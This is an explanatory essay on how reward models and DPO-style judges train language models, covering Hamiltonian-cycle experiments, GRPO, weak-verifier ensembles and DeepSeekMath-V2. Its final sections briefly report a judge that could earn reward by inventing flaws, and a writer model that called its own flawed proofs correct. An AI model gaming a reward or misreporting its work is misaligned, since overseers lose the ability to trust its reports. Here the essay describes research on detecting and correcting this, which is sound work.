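A DPO-trained judge's score measures only the relative change in a response's probability from training, so a response can score well and still be extremely unlikely. Suppose right answers start with a total probability of one in a billion. If training doubles the probability of every right answer and leaves the wrong ones almost unchanged, the model will score every right answer above every wrong one, but it will still write a right answer only about twice in a billion attempts.

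Razin and colleagues prove this in general. To rank every right answer above every wrong one by a score margin of δ, the total probability of right answers needs to grow by no more than a factor of

e^(δ/β)

where β is DPO's weight on drift. If the starting model almost never writes a right answer, the trained model may still almost never write one.

They tested this on Hamiltonian cycles, routes that visit every point in a network exactly once and return to the start. Such routes are easy to check, but nobody knows a fast method that always finds one. The researchers trained billion-parameter Pythia models on pairs in which only the chosen response was a valid route. On new networks, the DPO-trained model, used as a judge, picked the valid route 99.3% of the time, compared with 98.0% for a separate reward model. But when the same model had to write routes, it produced no valid ones, even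 for the networks it had trained on.

The model had learned almost perfectly what separated good responses from bad, but it still couldn't write a good one, which also limits the claim that contrast teaches a model to correct itself.

Razin and colleagues think DPO-trained models judge badly because they rely too much on exact wording. After training on a pair, a separate reward model changes its score for some other response roughly in proportion to

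h · (h⁺ − h⁻)

where h, h⁺ and h⁻ are the model's internal states after reading the new, chosen and rejected responses. Responses with similar meanings tend to have similar internal states, so a paraphrase of the chosen response gains too.

In a DPO-trained model, the effect of training on one response on another's score depends on which tokens they share. Making one token more probable takes probability from others that could appear in the same place, and those are often synonyms. Training on "Yes, I agree" can therefore lower the score of "Sure, that's right".

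To show this, the researchers trained both kinds of judge to prefer four ways of agreeing with a statement over four ways of disagreeing. Both were perfect on the original wordings. When the researchers paraphrased the responses, the separate reward models were still perfect, but the DPO-style judges were right only about 2% of the time.

The difference was smaller with realistic data. These are average accuracies for six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, after training on a general chat dataset:

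| Test responses | Separate reward model | DPO-style judge |
|---|---|---|
| New chat responses | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Chat responses, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |

The DPO-style judges did better on mathematics and code, and Razin and colleagues leave the reasons to future work. So separate reward models don't always generalize better, although one explanation that Swamy and colleagues considered suggests they would.

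### Where the two accounts conflict

Swamy and colleagues count the poor judgment of DPO-trained models as evidence for their hypothesis, because a model that has to learn the more complicated task of writing should make more mistakes. Razin and colleagues reply that such a model can judge well without learning to write, so the difficulty of writing doesn't explain its mistakes. They accept that this difficulty may explain why online training produces models that write better.

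Razin and colleagues prove that a good DPO-style judge can exist without being a good writer, but they don't prove that training will find one from a small number of comparisons. In the Hamiltonian-cycle experiment, both kinds of judge had enough examples to become almost perfect, so the experiment can't test Swamy and colleagues' hypothesis about which kind needs fewer examples.

But sensitivity to wording could explain some of the results that Swamy and colleagues cite. ROUGE-L rewards exact words, so a model that relies on them should be at no disadvantage there, and the online advantage did disappear in that test. It's less clear why two-word summaries would have the same effect. An experiment that varied the number of comparisons and the wording separately might settle the question, but neither group ran one.

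### Rankings and right-or-wrong answers

In 2021, Askell and colleagues compared two ways of training a model to judge responses. One model learned to imitate the better response in each pair, and they used its log-probabilities as scores. The other learned to score the better response higher. The second method did better mainly on tasks where quality comes in degrees, but they did not measure how well either model wrote responses.

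The graded tasks included choosing the better summary, the more sensible continuation of a story and the more pleasant of two situations. The right-or-wrong tasks included predicting the last word of a passage and telling whether code passed its tests. The code task used about 500,000 Python functions, with several model-written versions of each. The imitating model and the comparing model were about equally good at picking a working version from many samples.

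Askell and colleagues think imitation does badly on graded tasks because a developer has to either train on only the best demonstrations, which leaves little data, or include the rest, which teaches the model to imitate mediocre work. If every correct program is equally acceptable, a developer can train on all of them.

Training a judge had helped more in an experiment on mathematics problems from the same year. Askell and colleagues suggest that their models were already good at imitation because they had been trained on a lot of Python. If so, comparisons add little when a model has already seen plenty of good examples, whether or not answers are simply right or wrong. These judges also couldn't run the code, as most people do when checking it, so judging may not have been easier than writing here.

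### One bit at a time

A comparison has two possible outcomes, so it can supply at most one bit of information, the amount in the result of a fair coin toss. It supplies less if the outcome is predictable or the labeller is unreliable. If a model can already predict with 90% confidence which response a labeller will choose, learning the answer adds 0.47 bits on average. A label that matches the majority view 85% of the time provides only 0.39 bits about which response the majority would choose, even when both responses were equally likely to be the majority's choice beforehand.

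Ranking several responses at once is more efficient, but by less than the number of pairs suggests. When Ouyang and colleagues had labellers rank nine responses, each ranking gave 36 pairs, but many of the 36 results follow from the others. There are 362,880 ways to order nine responses, so a ranking contains at most 18.5 bits, while 36 independent comparisons could contain up to 36.

A demonstration can contain far more information than a comparison. If a model would have written a particular 40-token summary once in a trillion attempts, seeing it supplies about 40 bits, as much as 40 perfectly informative comparisons. Much of that information is about the author's choice of words rather than quality. But when a model lacks a specific fact or procedure, a demonstration can contain it outright, whereas from comparisons the model has to narrow it down at most one bit at a time.

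The 1.4 million comparisons used to train Llama 2 held at most 1.4 million bits about annotators' choices, or 175 kilobytes. That is very little information for teaching a model to write, so the model must have acquired most of its knowledge in earlier training. One bit can still be valuable if it indicates which of the model's existing tendencies to strengthen, which may be why Geng and colleagues could improve a strong model with pairs of weak responses.

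### Practice needs something to reward

Online training can only strengthen responses that the model already writes at least occasionally. In *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Sagtani and Garg (2026) compared it with training on demonstrations, using a task that requires specialist knowledge. Each problem describes a failed training run on GPUs, the chips that most AI developers use. The model has to name the fault, calculate quantities such as the true batch size, and correct the settings. A program scores each answer from 0 to 1, with partial credit.

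They began with Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct, which scored 0.311 on the hard problems. One pass of SFT on 1,200 correct answers raised this to 0.785. Fifteen steps of reinforcement learning, with the program supplying the reward, raised it only to 0.314. Because 15 steps is very few, Sagtani and Garg ran a longer experiment:

| Training | Hard problems | Unfamiliar variants |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.309 | 0.340 |
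| 60 steps of reinforcement learning | 0.325 | 0.370 |
| Two passes of SFT | 0.828 | 0.855 |
| Two passes of SFT, then 60 steps of reinforcement learning | 0.830 | 0.858 |

The judge in this experiment was never wrong, so bad judgment can't explain why practice helped so little. Part of the reason may be the algorithm, GRPO. It has the model write a group of answers to each problem and rewards each one according to how far it scores above or below the group's average. If all eight answers in a group score 0.6, none is above average and the model learns nothing from them.

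After SFT, this may have happened often. On 95 of the 160 hard problems where the model still made mistakes, its three test answers all had the same score, which suggests it was making the same mistake each time. Sagtani and Garg consider this explanation likely but have not yet tested it.

The same problem arises when right answers are rare. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time and the reward is pass or fail, eight attempts will all fail 92% of the time. If it solves the problem half the time, all eight attempts get the same reward less than 1% of the time. The untrained model in this experiment earned partial credit, so it wasn't quite in the same position as the model that never wrote a valid Hamiltonian cycle.

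The comparison also favoured demonstrations because the program that made the problems supplied perfect answers for almost nothing, whereas human experts would have charged for them and made mistakes. The researchers tested one small model with one algorithm, and 60 steps is still a short run. Their result is a good reason to collect demonstrations first when they are cheap and correct, but it provides little evidence about tasks where nobody can write them.

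### An accurate judge can be a poor teacher

Askell and colleagues expected a model trained by reinforcement learning to improve roughly in line with its reward model's ability to judge. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that this doesn't always happen. If a reward model gives nearly the same score to everything the writing model produces, learning is slow, even if it ranks the responses correctly. The writing model can learn faster from a less accurate reward model whose scores vary more.

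The best reward model therefore depends on the model being trained. A reward model might clearly separate a weak model's good and bad essays but give a stronger model's essays almost identical scores. Razin and colleagues found that separate reward models usually spread their scores more widely than DPO-style judges did, which may be another reason online training works well.

### Good answers that the judge passes over

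Even when a model does write a right answer, the judge has to find it. Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2026), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, had Llama 3.3 70B write 100 answers to each question in four benchmarks of mathematics, science and general knowledge. They then compared ways of choosing one:

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Take the first answer | 68.4% |
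| Take the most common answer | 72.2% |
| Use the reward model ranked highest on a public leaderboard | 72.7% |
| Average the scores of ten leading reward models | 69.1% |
| Weaver, a weighted combination of 33 judges | 87.7% |
| Perfect judge | 91.9% |

The single reward model achieved 18% of the improvement that a perfect judge would have made, while Weaver achieved 82%. Three of the benchmarks are multiple-choice, so some right answers may have been lucky guesses with bad reasoning, which a careful judge might have had good reason to reject.

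Saad-Falcon and colleagues use "generation-verification gap" to mean how far the actual judge falls short of a perfect one. Most of the other researchers use the term for a judge's advantage over a writer, so a large gap is desirable in their papers but undesirable in this one.

Weaver works by giving more weight to more accurate judges. It estimates their accuracy mostly without an answer key, from how often they agree. In a simplified version, each judge is equally accurate on right and wrong answers, and judges make mistakes independently. If two judges have accuracies a and b, then

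2 × (rate of agreement) − 1 = (2a − 1)(2b − 1)

Three judges give three such equations, enough to find all three accuracies. If pairs of them agree 74%, 66% and 62% of the time, their accuracies must be 90%, 80% and 70%, assuming they do better than chance. Weaver also uses a small set of labelled answers, about 1% of the data, to estimate how many answers are right. Judges that tend to make the same mistakes agree even when they are wrong, and Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that adding more judges helped less and less for this reason.

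The same weakness affects methods that use a judge to guide the writer partway through a solution. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) reports that these methods work less well as problems become harder or less familiar, and traces this to the judge's mistakes. A writer often needs the most help on such problems.

### Keeping the judge ahead of the writer

As a writer improves, its remaining mistakes become harder to find, so a judge that doesn't improve too will eventually be unable to help it get better. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) describe a way to train both together on mathematical proofs. Models trained only to reach correct final answers often accepted proofs with obvious errors, so the researchers did not begin with a judge that was better than the writer.

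They first had mathematicians score proofs as 1 for complete and rigorous, 0.5 for sound with minor errors, and 0 for fundamentally flawed. A model then learned to list a proof's flaws and predict its score. If s is the mathematicians' score and s′ is the prediction, the reward was

1 − |s′ − s|

A judge can still earn this reward by giving a bad proof the right score while inventing the flaws it lists. Shao and colleagues therefore trained another model to check whether the reported flaws were real and justified the score. Using this checking model raised the average quality of the judge's reports from 0.85 to 0.96, as measured by the checking model itself, while the predicted scores stayed equally accurate.

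They then trained a writer, using the judge's score as its reward. When asked to assess its own proofs, the writer tended to call them correct even when the separate judge easily found errors. So they gave the writer 76% of its reward for the proof and 24% for an accurate assessment of it. The writer now earned more for honestly reporting an error than for falsely claiming success, and more still for finding and fixing the error before finishing.

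To keep the judge improving, they needed labels for new proofs whose errors were hard to find. They had the judge examine each proof many times and had the checking model review every reported flaw. If enough of the reports giving the lowest score held up, the proof received that score. If no reported flaw held up, it scored 1. They discarded unclear cases or sent them to mathematicians. Like Leike's proposal for supervising AI, this method relies on flaws being easier to confirm than to find. In the last two rounds of training, it replaced human labelling entirely, and they found that its labels agreed well with experts' judgments.

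Repetition helps because a judge that usually misses a flaw may find it eventually. If each examination independently has a 10% chance of finding the flaw, 64 examinations have a 99.9% chance of finding it at least once. But if the judge can't recognize that kind of flaw at all, 64 examinations are no better than one, and the process will label the bad proof as perfect. Training on that label would teach the judge to keep missing the flaw.

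For the hardest problems, the finished model wrote 64 proofs, examined each one 64 times, and revised the best for up to 16 rounds. Mathematicians then marked the results. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. When it failed to solve a problem completely, it could usually identify what was wrong with its proof.
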